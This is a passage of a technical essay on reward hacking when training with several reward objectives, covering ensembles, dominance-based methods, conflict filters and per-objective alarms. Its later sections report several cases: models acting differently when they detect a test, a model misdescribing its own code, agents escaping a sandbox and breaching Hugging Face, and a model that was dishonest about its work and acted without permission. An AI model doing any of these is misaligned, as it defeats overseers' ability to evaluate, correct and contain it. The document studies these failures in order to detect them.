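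Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that ensembles reduce reward hacking. In the same year, Eisenstein and colleagues compared several ways of combining ensemble members. Some were more effective than others, but none eliminated reward hacking, because members can share errors.

The effect of shared errors is easy to calculate. Suppose each member's error has one part that all members share and another part of its own, with the shared part accounting for a fraction $\rho$ of the variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $n$ members then has an error with variance

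$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Adding members reduces only the second term. With $\sigma$ equal to 1, the typical size of the error is:

| Members | No shared error | Half the variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

If the ensemble members share half their variance, going from 5 to 100 members helps very little. Optimisation makes this worse because it selects answers that the average overrates, and in a large ensemble those are mostly answers on which the members make the same mistake.

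Zhang and colleagues list benchmark results consistent with this for ensembles of three scalar models that differed only in their random seeds. At 2 billion parameters, with 40,000 comparisons, the ensemble scored 65.2 on RewardBench, 1.0 point above a single model, while SMORM's scalar head beat the single model by 6.8 points. With ten times as many comparisons, the ensemble gained 2.8 points and SMORM 4.6. Three models trained on the same comparisons seem to have learned many of the same mistakes, whereas the ratings gave SMORM information that the comparisons lacked. However, a higher RewardBench score doesn't always make a reward model harder to exploit.

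### A proof that ensembles help

In May 2026, researchers at Apple gave the practice a theoretical justification. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from the standard objective of maximising the reward minus a KL penalty of strength β. The policy that solves it exactly is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

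Errors in the reward therefore have an exponential effect. If a reward model overrates an answer by 0.3 and β is 0.3, the answer becomes 2.7 times as likely, relative to an equally good answer with an accurate score. If β is 0.1, it becomes 20 times as likely. This is why training with a weak penalty (a small β) so easily leads to reward hacking.

The researchers then consider an ensemble of $n$ reward models $r_1, \dots, r_n$, each drawn independently from the same distribution, as separate training runs might be. They assume that the rewards are bounded and that for every prompt and response

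$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_i(x,y)\big] = r^*(x,y)$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward. In other words, any one model may be wrong about an answer, but the errors cancel out on average. As the ensemble grows, the true reward earned by a policy optimised for its average then approaches the best that any policy could earn under the same penalty. The shortfall shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many members halve the bound on it.

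This is consistent with the finding that hacking survives in ensembles, because the assumption excludes the errors that cause the hacking. Training runs with different random seeds may be independent, but they use the same comparisons. If the annotators favoured confident answers regardless of accuracy, every run tends to learn that preference, and averaging over all possible runs doesn't remove it. A very large ensemble would then approach the policy that is best under the annotators' biased standard. Monteiro Paes and colleagues state this limitation and leave systematic bias to future work. Their main experiments, on summarisation and safety, test other parts of the theory and don't include an ensemble.

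The proof is even less useful for reward vectors. Heads that score different objectives estimate different quantities, so there is no reason to expect the errors of a correctness head and a brevity head to cancel. Developers could reduce the random error in every entry of the vector by training an ensemble for each objective, but this would cost several times as much.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also suggest including the strength of preferences in the training data, which fits SMORM's results. A reward model trained on comparisons can predict every choice correctly and still be badly wrong about the size of the gaps in reward between responses, and those gaps determine how strongly the policy shifts. Ratings on a fixed scale record the strength of preferences, whether they cover five objectives or one.

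### Which reward breaks first

Separate failures are easier to see in image generation, because exploits often leave visible damage. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* describes a run that trained one image generator on four reward models at once. CLIP and ICT score how well an image matches its prompt, while HPS and HP predict which images people will prefer. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o checked the images for damage. If it found any, the system removed the reward model that seemed responsible and returned to an earlier checkpoint.

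| Reward model | Accuracy in predicting human choices | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60.3% | Removed at step 600 |
| HPS | 72.9% | Removed at step 200 |
| ICT | 87.6% | Kept |
| HP | 88.5% | Kept |

In a single run, the two less accurate reward models failed and the two more accurate ones did not, as the researchers had predicted. But the least accurate model lasted three times as long as the second least accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine the order in which they fail. When the researchers trained image generators on one reward at a time, those trained on the more accurate models, ICT and HP, also produced damaged images, though the damage from ICT was the mildest.

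It is also uncertain whether GPT-4o identified the right reward model. Its judgments matched those of human experts in 90.5% of 200 test cases, and the experts also identified HPS as the cause of the damage from step 200. But an exploited reward should normally rise, and on the one prompt for which the researchers published scores over time, HPS's average fell from 0.256 at step 100 to 0.245 at step 300, while ICT's rose from 0.78 to 0.87.

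The damage differed by reward model. CLIP led to blurred, pixelated textures, HPS to excessive colour and vertical stripes, HP to artefacts along edges, and ICT to a loss of depth. Each pattern looked much the same across training methods. These reward models therefore have different weaknesses, which developers need if one score is to reveal that another is being exploited.

The results of training on an equal-weight sum also suggest that the four models score images largely independently. Compared with the original generator's images, 83.0% of the new images scored higher on HPS, 52.1% on HP, 51.1% on ICT and 47.4% on CLIP. If the four results were unrelated, 10.5% of images would have improved on all four, compared with the actual 12.7%. A reviewer who saw all four scores would have noticed that most of the progress was on HPS.

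Reward models that measure similar things are less useful as checks on each other. Training on CLIP alone for 400 steps raised its score by 7.3% and ICT's by 6.2%, while HPS fell by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%. Although ICT is far more accurate than CLIP, its score did not reveal the decline. Some of ICT's rise may have reflected a real improvement, with images matching their prompts better while becoming less attractive. In either case, the decline appeared only in HPS and HP, which have a different purpose.

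Removing the suspect reward models worked better than keeping them as a check. In one comparison, 14.9% of images improved on all four scores when GPT-4o inspected the training run, compared with 7.4% when it did not, even though the inspected run had stopped rewarding two of the four. The inspected run also returned to undamaged checkpoints, which may account for part of the gain.

### A second reward as a brake

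In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, a generator trained to include requested objects stopped producing backgrounds. Adding HPS as a second reward delayed this loss but did not prevent it. The evidence is a set of example images, and the paper does not measure when the loss began in each run.

The second reward may simply have slowed training. In a related experiment, the researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 300 iterations. The model scored 0.976 out of 1 for including the right objects when they used the object reward alone, and 0.924 when they added CLIP and HPS with equal weights.

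In the study, the KL penalty also delayed the shortcuts, but when runs with and without it reached similar rewards, the images had similar faults. The researchers concluded that the penalty mainly changes how long hacking takes. They don't report the same comparison for the second reward, HPS. The richer backgrounds in their examples suggest that HPS did more than slow the run, because it rewarded scenery that the object reward ignored. Without images from runs that reached the same object score, it is unclear how much more it did.

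Separate outputs had a more measurable benefit in the network that predicts rewards for PPO. The researchers compared a version with a single output for all three rewards to one with an output for each. On the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, separate outputs raised the object score from 0.424 to 0.499 and improved the other two scores. A single output had to fit all three rewards at once, even though they have different scales and depend on different features of an image. As with SMORM, separating the objectives helped a network learn, whether or not one score could be used to detect errors in another.

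## Whether dominance leaves enough to learn from

Scores that measure different things make the best checks on each other, but they also disagree more often. Dominance ranks one response above another only if no score disagrees, so it ranks fewer pairs as developers add objectives, especially independent ones.

### How many pairs dominance decides

Suppose two responses have scores on k independent objectives, and the scores are continuous, so ties never happen. Each response is equally likely to lead on any one objective. The first leads on all k with probability $(1/2)^k$, and so does the second, so dominance decides a share of pairs equal to

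$$2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k = 2^{1-k}$$

Real scores are usually somewhat correlated. Suppose each score is the sum of a part common to all objectives and a separate part with the same distribution, so any two scores have a correlation of 0.5. Let $c$ be the first response's lead on the common part and $e_i$ its lead on the separate part of objective i. The first response leads on every objective if $-c$ is smaller than every $e_i$. These k + 1 numbers are independent and have the same distribution, so the probability of this is 1/(k + 1). The second response is equally likely to lead on every objective, so dominance decides 2/(k + 1) of pairs.

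Eight responses form 28 pairs, of which dominance would decide the following on average:

| Objectives | Share decided, independent scores | Pairs out of 28 | Share decided, correlation of 0.5 | Pairs out of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 14 | 67% | 18.7 |
| 3 | 25% | 7 | 50% | 14 |
| 5 | 6.25% | 1.75 | 33% | 9.3 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.05 | 18% | 5.1 |

With ten independent objectives, at least 94% of eight-response groups would contain no decided pair, so training only on dominance would get no signal from them. Developers would need 33 responses per prompt to get one decided pair on average. Ranking by layers doesn't solve this, because on average 7.95 of the eight responses would be in the first layer, where a weighted sum determines the order. Li, Qian and colleagues, who use such a ranking, acknowledge that the share of non-dominated responses can grow with the number of objectives.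 They reply that ranking small groups takes little compute, but that doesn't address the lack of decided pairs.

Correlation between the scores raises the number of decided pairs at ten objectives from almost none to about five. But it also makes the scores less useful as independent checks. The part they share may be an error, such as a bonus that every head gives to a confident tone. Dominance would then decide more pairs and get more of them wrong.

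In existing datasets, the share of pairs that dominance can decide seems to depend more on how often the objectives conflict than on how many there are. Dominance could decide up to 82% of pairs in HelpSteer, which has five objectives, but fewer than half in BeaverTails, whose two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness, often conflict.

Pass-or-fail scores also leave more to learn from, because a tie on one objective doesn't prevent dominance. If each response passes each check half the time, independently, the first does at least as well as the second on all k checks with probability $(3/4)^k$. Subtracting the cases in which the two results are identical, and counting both directions, gives

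$$2\left[\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^k - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k\right]$$

This is 41% for five checks and 11% for ten.

### Errors in the comparisons

Suppose the scorers identify the better response 90% of the time on each objective, with independent errors. With five objectives, a response that is better on all of them will score higher on all of them only 59% of the time, since $0.9^5 = 0.59$. With ten objectives, the figure is 35%.

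Errors also create false dominance. With five independent objectives, the scores still show dominance in 6.25% of pairs, but 41% of those pairs actually involve a trade-off. Most of these mistakes are mild. Among all pairs where the scores show dominance, the apparent winner actually leads on at least four of the five objectives in 92% of cases and trails on all five in only one in 100,000. The larger problem is that errors remove correct pairs from an already small supply.

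### Results with up to five requirements

Yamashita and colleagues provide some evidence that the supply can be large enough. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on prompts with one to five requirements that a program could check. The table compares their method, POLPO, with GRPO trained on the share of requirements met. It shows the percentage of test responses that met every requirement, averaged over three training runs.

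| Requirements | GRPO | POLPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.1 | 92.1 |
| 2 | 66.0 | 69.7 |
| 3 | 48.7 | 54.9 |
| 4 | 28.8 | 33.8 |
| 5 | 20.5 | 26.2 |

POLPO's lead grew from 2.0 points to 5.7 as requirements were added, although the results for five requirements varied by several points between runs. If dominance had left too few pairs to learn from, the lead should have shrunk. DPO trained on the same dominance pairs did nearly as well, reaching 25.2% on prompts with five requirements. But one model was trained on all the prompts, so what it learned from the easier ones could also have helped it with the harder ones.

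Results on short Python problems depended more on the training method. A 0.6-billion-parameter model solved 44.7% of them when trained with POLPO and 42.5% when trained with GRPO on the share of tests passed. It solved only 40.5% when Yamashita and colleagues used dominance to set GRPO's advantages. Dominance comparisons can therefore be informative even if some training methods use them poorly.

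In the task of completing a small program, POLPO learned from 60 tests at once. If programs passed each test independently half the time, one would dominate the other in fewer than one pair in ten million. But the actual tests were far from independent, because one wrong branch could make a program fail on many inputs together. Rewarding only complete success gave the model even less to learn from. Within 512,000 attempts, GRPO with that reward never reached a 90% chance of writing a correct program.

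Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge that a group in which no response dominates another gives POLPO no signal, even if every response fails some requirement. They expect this to limit learning when responses meet different, conflicting sets of requirements.

### Filtering out conflicting responses

Some researchers keep the sum but remove conflicting responses from the main update. *GD2PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from GDPO, which normalises the objectives separately within the group before adding them. If a response is above average on one objective and below average on another, its positive and negative advantages partly cancel. GD2PO's strict filter sets the combined advantage of any such response to zero. It then multiplies the whole update for that prompt by the fraction of responses that remain, so prompts with more conflict have less influence.

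The filter would remove three of the four invented answers, because A, B and C are each above average on at least one objective and below it on another. Only D remains, and training makes it slightly less likely because it is above average on no objective. The filter stops the algorithm from reinforcing B, but it also discards the fact that A dominates C.

A strict filter has the same difficulty with many objectives as dominance. If a response is equally likely to be above or below average on each of k independent objectives, all k signs agree with probability $2^{1-k}$, so with ten objectives the filter would keep about one response in 500. Liu, Liu and colleagues also tested a softer filter, which keeps a response if enough of its advantage survives the cancellation:

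$$\frac{\left|\sum_i w_i A_i\right|}{\sum_i \left|w_i A_i\right|} > \tau$$

Here $A_i$ is the response's advantage on objective i, $w_i$ is the objective's weight and $\tau$ is a threshold. In the tool-calling experiments, the strict filter generally gave higher accuracy with two rewards and the softer filter with three, as expected if the strict filter discards too much when objectives are added.

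The gains were small. On API-Bank, which tests whether a model calls the right software tools with the right arguments, the strict filter beat the better of GRPO and GDPO by 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points on three models with two rewards. The standard deviation of accuracy across five runs was between 1.0 and 6.4 points.

Another of their experiments shows that conflicting responses are still useful. They ranked the responses to each prompt by how much of the advantage remained and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on one half or the other. The model reached 61.8% accuracy on the half with the least conflict and 60.7% on the half with the most, compared with 61.6% for GDPO on all the responses.

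Conflict often became rare as training went on in tool calling, but it persisted throughout training in a task that rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. A filter therefore keeps discarding responses in the kind of task that most needs a way to handle conflict.

### Recovering dominance pairs

GPDPO, by Xu and colleagues, keeps the filter but uses the removed responses differently. They examined a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with the filter on two rewards. Of the responses the filter removed, 23% matched the reference tool calls exactly, and 88% either dominated or lost to at least one of the three other responses in their group.

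The filter's decisions also depended on which other responses the model sampled, although dominance between any two responses does not. When Xu and colleagues enlarged groups from four responses to 64, the decision changed for 16% of the original responses when there were two rewards and 27% when there were three.

GPDPO finds every dominance pair that includes at least one filtered response. For each response y, with $|y|$ tokens, it calculates how much more likely the tokens have become, on average, since the model sampled them:

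$$u(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

It then adds a loss for each pair, similar to DPO's, in which $y_w$ dominates $y_l$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{filter}} + \lambda\,\operatorname{mean}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(y_w)-u(y_l))\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the usual loss on the responses that passed the filter, and the mean is over all the selected pairs. Both $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are 0.1. The added term changes only the probabilities of responses that were filtered out, using any retained response in a pair as a fixed reference. With the four invented answers, it would make A more likely relative to C. Dominance supplements the sum of the objectives' advantages, which the first term still uses.

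Xu and colleagues trained two models with rewards for correct tool calls and for longer reasoning, up to 512 words. The versions with three rewards also rewarded correct formatting. The percentages of API-Bank questions answered correctly were:

| Model and rewards | GRPO | GDPO | Filter alone | GPDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, two | 60.47 | 60.97 | 62.48 | 64.99 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, three | 59.80 | 61.14 | 62.48 | 63.32 |
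| Qwen3-4B, two | 64.82 | 65.49 | 64.66 | 66.00 |
| Qwen3-4B, three | 64.15 | 62.31 | 63.32 | 65.33 |

The most direct test of dominance used the smaller model and two rewards. Ordering the pairs by the total of the rewards instead of by dominance gave an accuracy of 61.81%, lower than with the filter alone. Extra comparisons were therefore not enough to produce the gain, and they seem to have helped only when the rewards agreed on the order.

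These differences are too small to be conclusive. API-Bank has 597 questions, so GPDPO's 2.5-point lead over the filter is 15 questions, and its 3.2-point lead over the total is 19. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of questions alone. Each result also comes from a single evaluation of a selected run, and Liu, Liu and colleagues' figures show that repeated runs on the same benchmark can differ by more than this.

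GPDPO came first in all four comparisons, which is more persuasive than its lead in any one of them. If all four methods were equally good and nobody had selected the runs, a given method would have a 1 in 256 chance of coming first every time. The size of the gain is less certain, because the main result uses the best of four values of λ that Xu and colleagues tried on the smaller model. Averaged over those four values, the gain over the filter was 1.7 points.

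The composition of the pairs raises another question. In the GPDPO run with two rewards, the method found 52,631 dominance pairs:

| Difference between the two responses | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better on correctness and length | 6,338 | 12% |
| Tied on length, better on correctness | 16,715 | 32% |
| Tied on correctness, better on length | 29,578 | 56% |

Excluding ties would have left about an eighth as many pairs. When Xu and colleagues required a lead on both rewards, accuracy fell to 63.48%, still higher than with the filter alone. More than half of the pairs favoured a response only because it contained more reasoning. This may have improved accuracy by encouraging the model to think for longer, in which case the gain depends on a useful length reward as well as on dominance. If the length reward had been poor, the same pairs would have trained the model to exploit it.

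Xu and colleagues tested only two and three rewards because they found no suitable benchmark with more. Their results provide little evidence about whether dominance would yield enough pairs with ten objectives.

### When one objective is easier

Even if dominance decides enough pairs, those pairs may favour an easy objective over the one that matters. One way to check is to use the two-objective model by Li, Woo and colleagues, in which a response aimed at brevity always achieves it, while correctness is harder. A response meets both objectives with probability η, whichever one it aims for. If a response aimed at correctness doesn't meet both, it is still correct with probability ρ. The following calculation applies their model to dominance and is not one of their published results.

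Draw one response of each kind, independently:

| Aimed at brevity | Aimed at correctness | Probability | Dominant response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Correct only, or neither | η(1 − η) | Aimed at brevity |
| Brief only | Neither | (1 − η)²(1 − ρ) | Aimed at brevity |
| Brief only | Both | η(1 − η) | Aimed at correctness |
| Brief only | Correct only | (1 − η)²ρ | None |
| Both | Both | η² | None |

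The two terms η(1 − η) cancel, so aiming for brevity has a net advantage of

$$(1-\eta)^2(1-\rho)$$

This is positive whenever η and ρ are both below 1. With η at 0.1 and ρ at 0.9, the response aimed at brevity dominates 17.1% of the time and the one aimed at correctness 9.0%. Dominance leaves the other 73.9% undecided. It correctly does not rank a brief wrong answer above a long correct one. But a failed attempt at correctness still loses to a brief wrong answer, and there are no failed attempts at brevity to offset this.

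Training could amplify this small edge until the model aims only for brevity. Suppose each response's advantage is the number of responses it dominates minus the number that dominate it. These advantages always add up to zero, and on average they are higher for responses aimed at brevity than for those aimed at correctness, whatever mixture the model currently produces. The later steps of Li, Woo and colleagues' proof need little more than these two properties, so the model would again end up aiming only for brevity if every update equalled its average. The argument doesn't cover POLPO, whose updates from a pair of responses shrink as the model comes to agree with the pair's ranking.

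Dominance offers so little protection here because, in the special case of two pass-or-fail objectives, it gives almost the same ranking as an equal-weight sum. Each ranks meeting both objectives above meeting one, and meeting one above meeting neither. They differ only on "correct only" and "brief only", which the sum treats as tied and dominance leaves unranked.

When there are more checks, dominance can prevent several easy checks from outweighing a hard one. In Yamashita and colleagues' small programming task, programs from the model trained with POLPO handled the input 33 correctly 99% of the time, while programs from the model trained with GRPO almost never did at the same stage of training.

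Results are less clear when experiments combine easy and hard objectives. Yamashita and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems while following other instructions, and tested it on 420 examples. With extended reasoning turned off, the model trained with POLPO followed all the instructions 81.4% of the time and solved 26.9% of the problems. The model trained with GRPO, using a reward only for complete success, followed them all 55.7% of the time but solved 31.4% of the problems. The calculation predicts this gain on the easier objective and loss on the harder one. But with extended reasoning turned on, POLPO did better on both objectives, solving 40.2% of the problems compared with 27.1% for GRPO.

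Li, Woo and colleagues also tested a rule adapted from Pareto-guided optimal transport, the image-generation method. With the brevity reward, their 4-billion-parameter model had a pass@4 of 20.3% under this rule, compared with 22.0% under a plain sum. This shows that taking dominance into account doesn't by itself prevent the collapse, but it doesn't test training on dominance pairs, because the rule still gives each response a single reward.

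Developers who know which objective comes first can apply a gate before comparing responses. If a wrong answer gets no credit for brevity, "brief only" counts as "neither", and a long correct answer dominates a brief wrong one. In the two-objective model, correctness then has a net advantage of $(1-\eta)^2\rho$. With η at 0.1 and ρ at 0.9, the share of decided pairs rises from 26% to 91%.

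## Whether watching each objective reveals what the total hides

Developers who train on a plain sum, without a gate or any use of dominance, can still record the individual scores. Recording them doesn't change the training reward, so a shortcut that raises the total is still rewarded, but it may let a team stop the run while the model can still recover. The team may have little time to act. In one of Li, Woo and colleagues' runs, removing the brevity reward about 20 steps after the shortcut took over was already too late for the model to recover.

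### What to record

Suppose each training step uses 128 prompts and a group of eight responses to each, for a total of 1,024 responses. The simplest record is each objective's mean score at every step. The score's variance within each group is also worth recording, because GRPO learns about an objective only from differences between responses to the same prompt. Yuan and colleagues instead track each score's variance over the whole batch, which can be high even when the model has nothing to learn from. If a model always solves half of the prompts and never solves the other half, the batch variance of a pass-or-fail accuracy score is 0.25, the highest possible value, but the variance within every group is zero.

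A team can also count the groups in which no response is correct. In the run where accuracy collapsed while the total rose, average accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090 in five steps. If all the problems were equally hard, the share of groups of eight with no correct response would have risen from 9% to 47%, since $0.742^8 = 0.09$ and $0.910^8 = 0.47$. Real problems differ in difficulty, which makes both shares larger.

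Correlations between objectives also need to be computed within each group of responses to the same prompt, because pooling responses to different prompts can reverse the sign. Suppose two answers to an easy prompt score (0.9, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.8) for correctness and brevity, and two answers to a hard prompt score (0.4, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.3). Across all four answers the correlation is +0.92, because the hard prompt lowers both scores. But for each prompt the more correct answer is longer, so the within-group correlation, which is the relevant one for GRPO, is −1. If this correlation becomes more negative during training, one objective may soon rise while the other falls.

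Means and correlations leave out how scores combine in individual responses. For this, Yuan and colleagues count a whole pattern of scores, the wrong answer that is well formatted and short:

$$\mathrm{SR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{I}\Big[\big(r_{\text{acc}}^{(m)},\, r_{\text{fmt}}^{(m)},\, r_{\text{len}}^{(m)}\big) = (0,1,1)\Big]$$

Here $M$ is the number of responses, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for a response that fits the pattern and 0 otherwise. By step 40 of their run, the means alone would have revealed the pattern. The format and length rewards added up to 1.883 out of 2, so if every score were pass or fail, at least 88% of responses met both requirements. Only 9% were correct, so at least 79% were short, well formatted and wrong. At step 35, the two rewards added up to 1.187, and by the same reasoning the share could have been anywhere from zero to 59%. The count is therefore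 more useful at step 35, when a team has a better chance of saving the run.

Ten pass-or-fail objectives have 1,024 possible patterns, as many as there are responses in the batch. A team would have to choose a few patterns to track, and perhaps add any other whose share suddenly grows.

Storing all this takes very little space if the scorers already return separate scores. Ten four-byte scores for each of 1,024 responses per step use about 20 megabytes over 500 steps. A team whose reward model returns only a total would first need other scorers.

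The last item is an audit score from a source that training never uses, such as human reviewers or a judge model from another family. It is the most expensive item, so a team would collect it for a sample of responses about every 50 steps.

### An alarm rule

Averages vary from batch to batch by chance, so an alarm needs a threshold. One workable rule compares two points in training and raises an alarm if, for some objective k,

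$$\Delta R > 3\,\mathrm{SE}(\Delta R) \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta r_k < -3\,\mathrm{SE}(\Delta r_k)$$

where $\Delta R$ is the change in the average total and $\Delta r_k$ is the change in the objective's average score. SE is the standard error, the typical size of the change that chance alone would produce.

The standard error depends on the prompts as well as the number of responses. Responses to one prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so eight of them carry less information than single responses to eight prompts. For a pass-or-fail score that averages $p$, with $M$ responses each time in groups of $G$,

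$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{new prompts}} = \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{M}\big(1+(G-1)\delta\big)}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}_{\text{same prompts}} = \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{M}(1-\delta)}$$

where $\delta$ is the share of the variation that comes from some prompts being harder than others. Training normally moves on to new prompts. The formula for the same prompts applies if the team sets aside a fixed panel and tests the model on it each time, and it assumes that the model's success rate changes equally on every prompt.

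With $p$ near 0.5 and groups of eight, the smallest measured fall that raises an alarm is:

| Comparison | 1,024 responses each time | 10,240 responses each time |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts equally hard | 6.6 points | 2.1 points |
| New prompts, δ = 0.5 | 14.1 points | 4.4 points |
| Same prompts, δ = 0.5 | 4.7 points | 1.5 points |

A real fall of exactly this size would raise the alarm only half the time. With 1,024 responses to new prompts, a fall would have to be about 20 points to have a 90% chance of being caught. A fixed panel is three times as sensitive, and testing it every ten steps would add about 10% to the number of responses the model must generate.

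Accuracy in Yuan and colleagues' run fell by 16.8 points. With 1,024 responses to new prompts and δ at 0.5, that drop is 4.8 standard errors, so the rule would detect it from two single batches. With 128 responses, the drop is 1.7 standard errors, and the team would have to average several steps to tell it from noise.

A lower threshold would catch smaller falls, but the false alarms add up. A team that checks ten objectives after each of 500 steps makes 5,000 comparisons. If no objective were really getting worse, a threshold of two standard errors would still produce up to 114 false alarms, compared with up to seven for a threshold of three. (Requiring the total to rise removes some of them.)

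Comparing neighbouring steps also misses slow declines. A model that loses 0.1 points of accuracy per step loses 20 points in 200 steps, even though the change between neighbouring batches never looks unusual. Yuan and colleagues' adaptive weights include a factor that grows when an objective is falling, but a decline this slow would raise that factor by only 0.4%. Their factor for lagging objectives would react later. A simple remedy is to compare each objective's average with its average from the start of the run as well as with a recent one.

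An alarm shows that the model has traded one objective for another, which is sometimes what the developers want. A model that learns to reason for longer should lose some brevity as it gains accuracy. Developers therefore have to decide beforehand how much of each objective they are willing to lose, say 2 points of accuracy but 20 of brevity. Like weights, these tolerances are an explicit trade-off, so developers who monitor each objective still have to choose how to balance them. The tolerances also have to be measurable, and detecting a 2-point fall in accuracy at three standard errors would take about 5,600 responses per check, even with a fixed panel and δ at 0.5.

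### When every score rises

The rule can't detect a score that rises while the quality it stands for falls, or harm to an attribute that nobody scores. In both cases every recorded score may improve. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of reward hacking, call the difference between the true reward and the training signal the proxy gap:

$$\Delta(x,y) = r^{*}(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y)$$

With separate scores, each objective has its own gap, which the audit estimates. If the training score for correctness rises by 10 points and audited correctness rises by 2 on the same scale, the estimated gap has grown by 8 points. The survey also warns that evaluators and models that adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots. An auditor may become less independent if the team keeps retraining it on the model's latest responses.

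Audits are too small to detect any but large declines. If reviewers mark 400 responses to different prompts as acceptable or not at each of two checkpoints, the measured change in the share of acceptable responses has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. With only ten audits in a run, a threshold of two standard errors would be reasonable, since it would give a false alarm for a single audited quality in about one run in four or five. But an audit with that threshold would miss most declines of less than 7 points.

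A team that picks its final model by audit score needs to audit that model again on a fresh sample. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and the team audits each on a separate set of 400 responses, the winner's score will be 4.7 points too high on average. This is a mild form of the error that occurs in best-of-n selection with a reward model.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and OpenAI acknowledges that this has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts,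 compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use.

The models' beliefs about what the test measured seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed it was a test. Attempts succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model guessed the purpose correctly, but 22.8% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models are a small sample.

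An alarm responds only to changes, so a constant gap between test and real use would not affect it. But the gap differed by 27 points between models, more than any threshold in the table above. If it can shift that much within one training run, a change in how the model interprets the audit could be mistaken for a change in its behaviour.

The distortion can also make a model look better than it is. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in 34% of attempts at one task, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative, but it gives auditors a reason not to dismiss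 an automated grader's flags too quickly. Some flagged attempts looked like the grader's mistakes until a closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own code.

### What frontier developers monitor

The monitoring OpenAI described in 2026 mostly covers what models do, not how their scores change. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI explains that a model working for hours can take steps that each look acceptable but lead to an outcome nobody would approve. It therefore added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session.

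OpenAI expanded this monitoring after July 2026, when its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers now inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to bypass safeguards. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If a critical security boundary has likely been breached, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that the system adds 20% to the inference compute it monitors.

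OpenAI tested the system by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. In September, when a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. Developers could test a per-objective alarm the same way with fewer resources, because a replay needs only the stored scores from earlier runs, including some that went wrong.

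In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the accompanying guidelines, under which developers should track how often models recognise tests, set thresholds for this that block further progress, and keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions. Serious alerts should also pause a run automatically. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, lists other headings from the guidelines, including dataset reviews, grader tuning and analysis of earlier runs.

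Separate scores would be most useful for tuning graders and analysing earlier runs. If a model has learned to fool one grader, that grader's score should have risen faster than the audited quality, and a stored total can't show which grader was fooled. But a company could follow all of these guidelines and still record only totals, so the guidelines are weak evidence about whether frontier teams plot each objective separately, and no evidence that any team trains by dominance.

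OpenAI seems to keep measurements separate when it decides whether to release a model. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after the model regressed from its predecessor in two areas. In an interview that thezvi quotes, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also pressed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. If OpenAI had averaged these results with capability scores, a gain in capability could have hidden both declines. However, these were tests of a release candidate, which come much later than an alarm during training would.

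OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates monitorability during training and again before deployment. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Less detail is available on Anthropic's practice. In a statement quoted in *anthropic has some alignment problems*, the company says it has extended its offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier models as agents.

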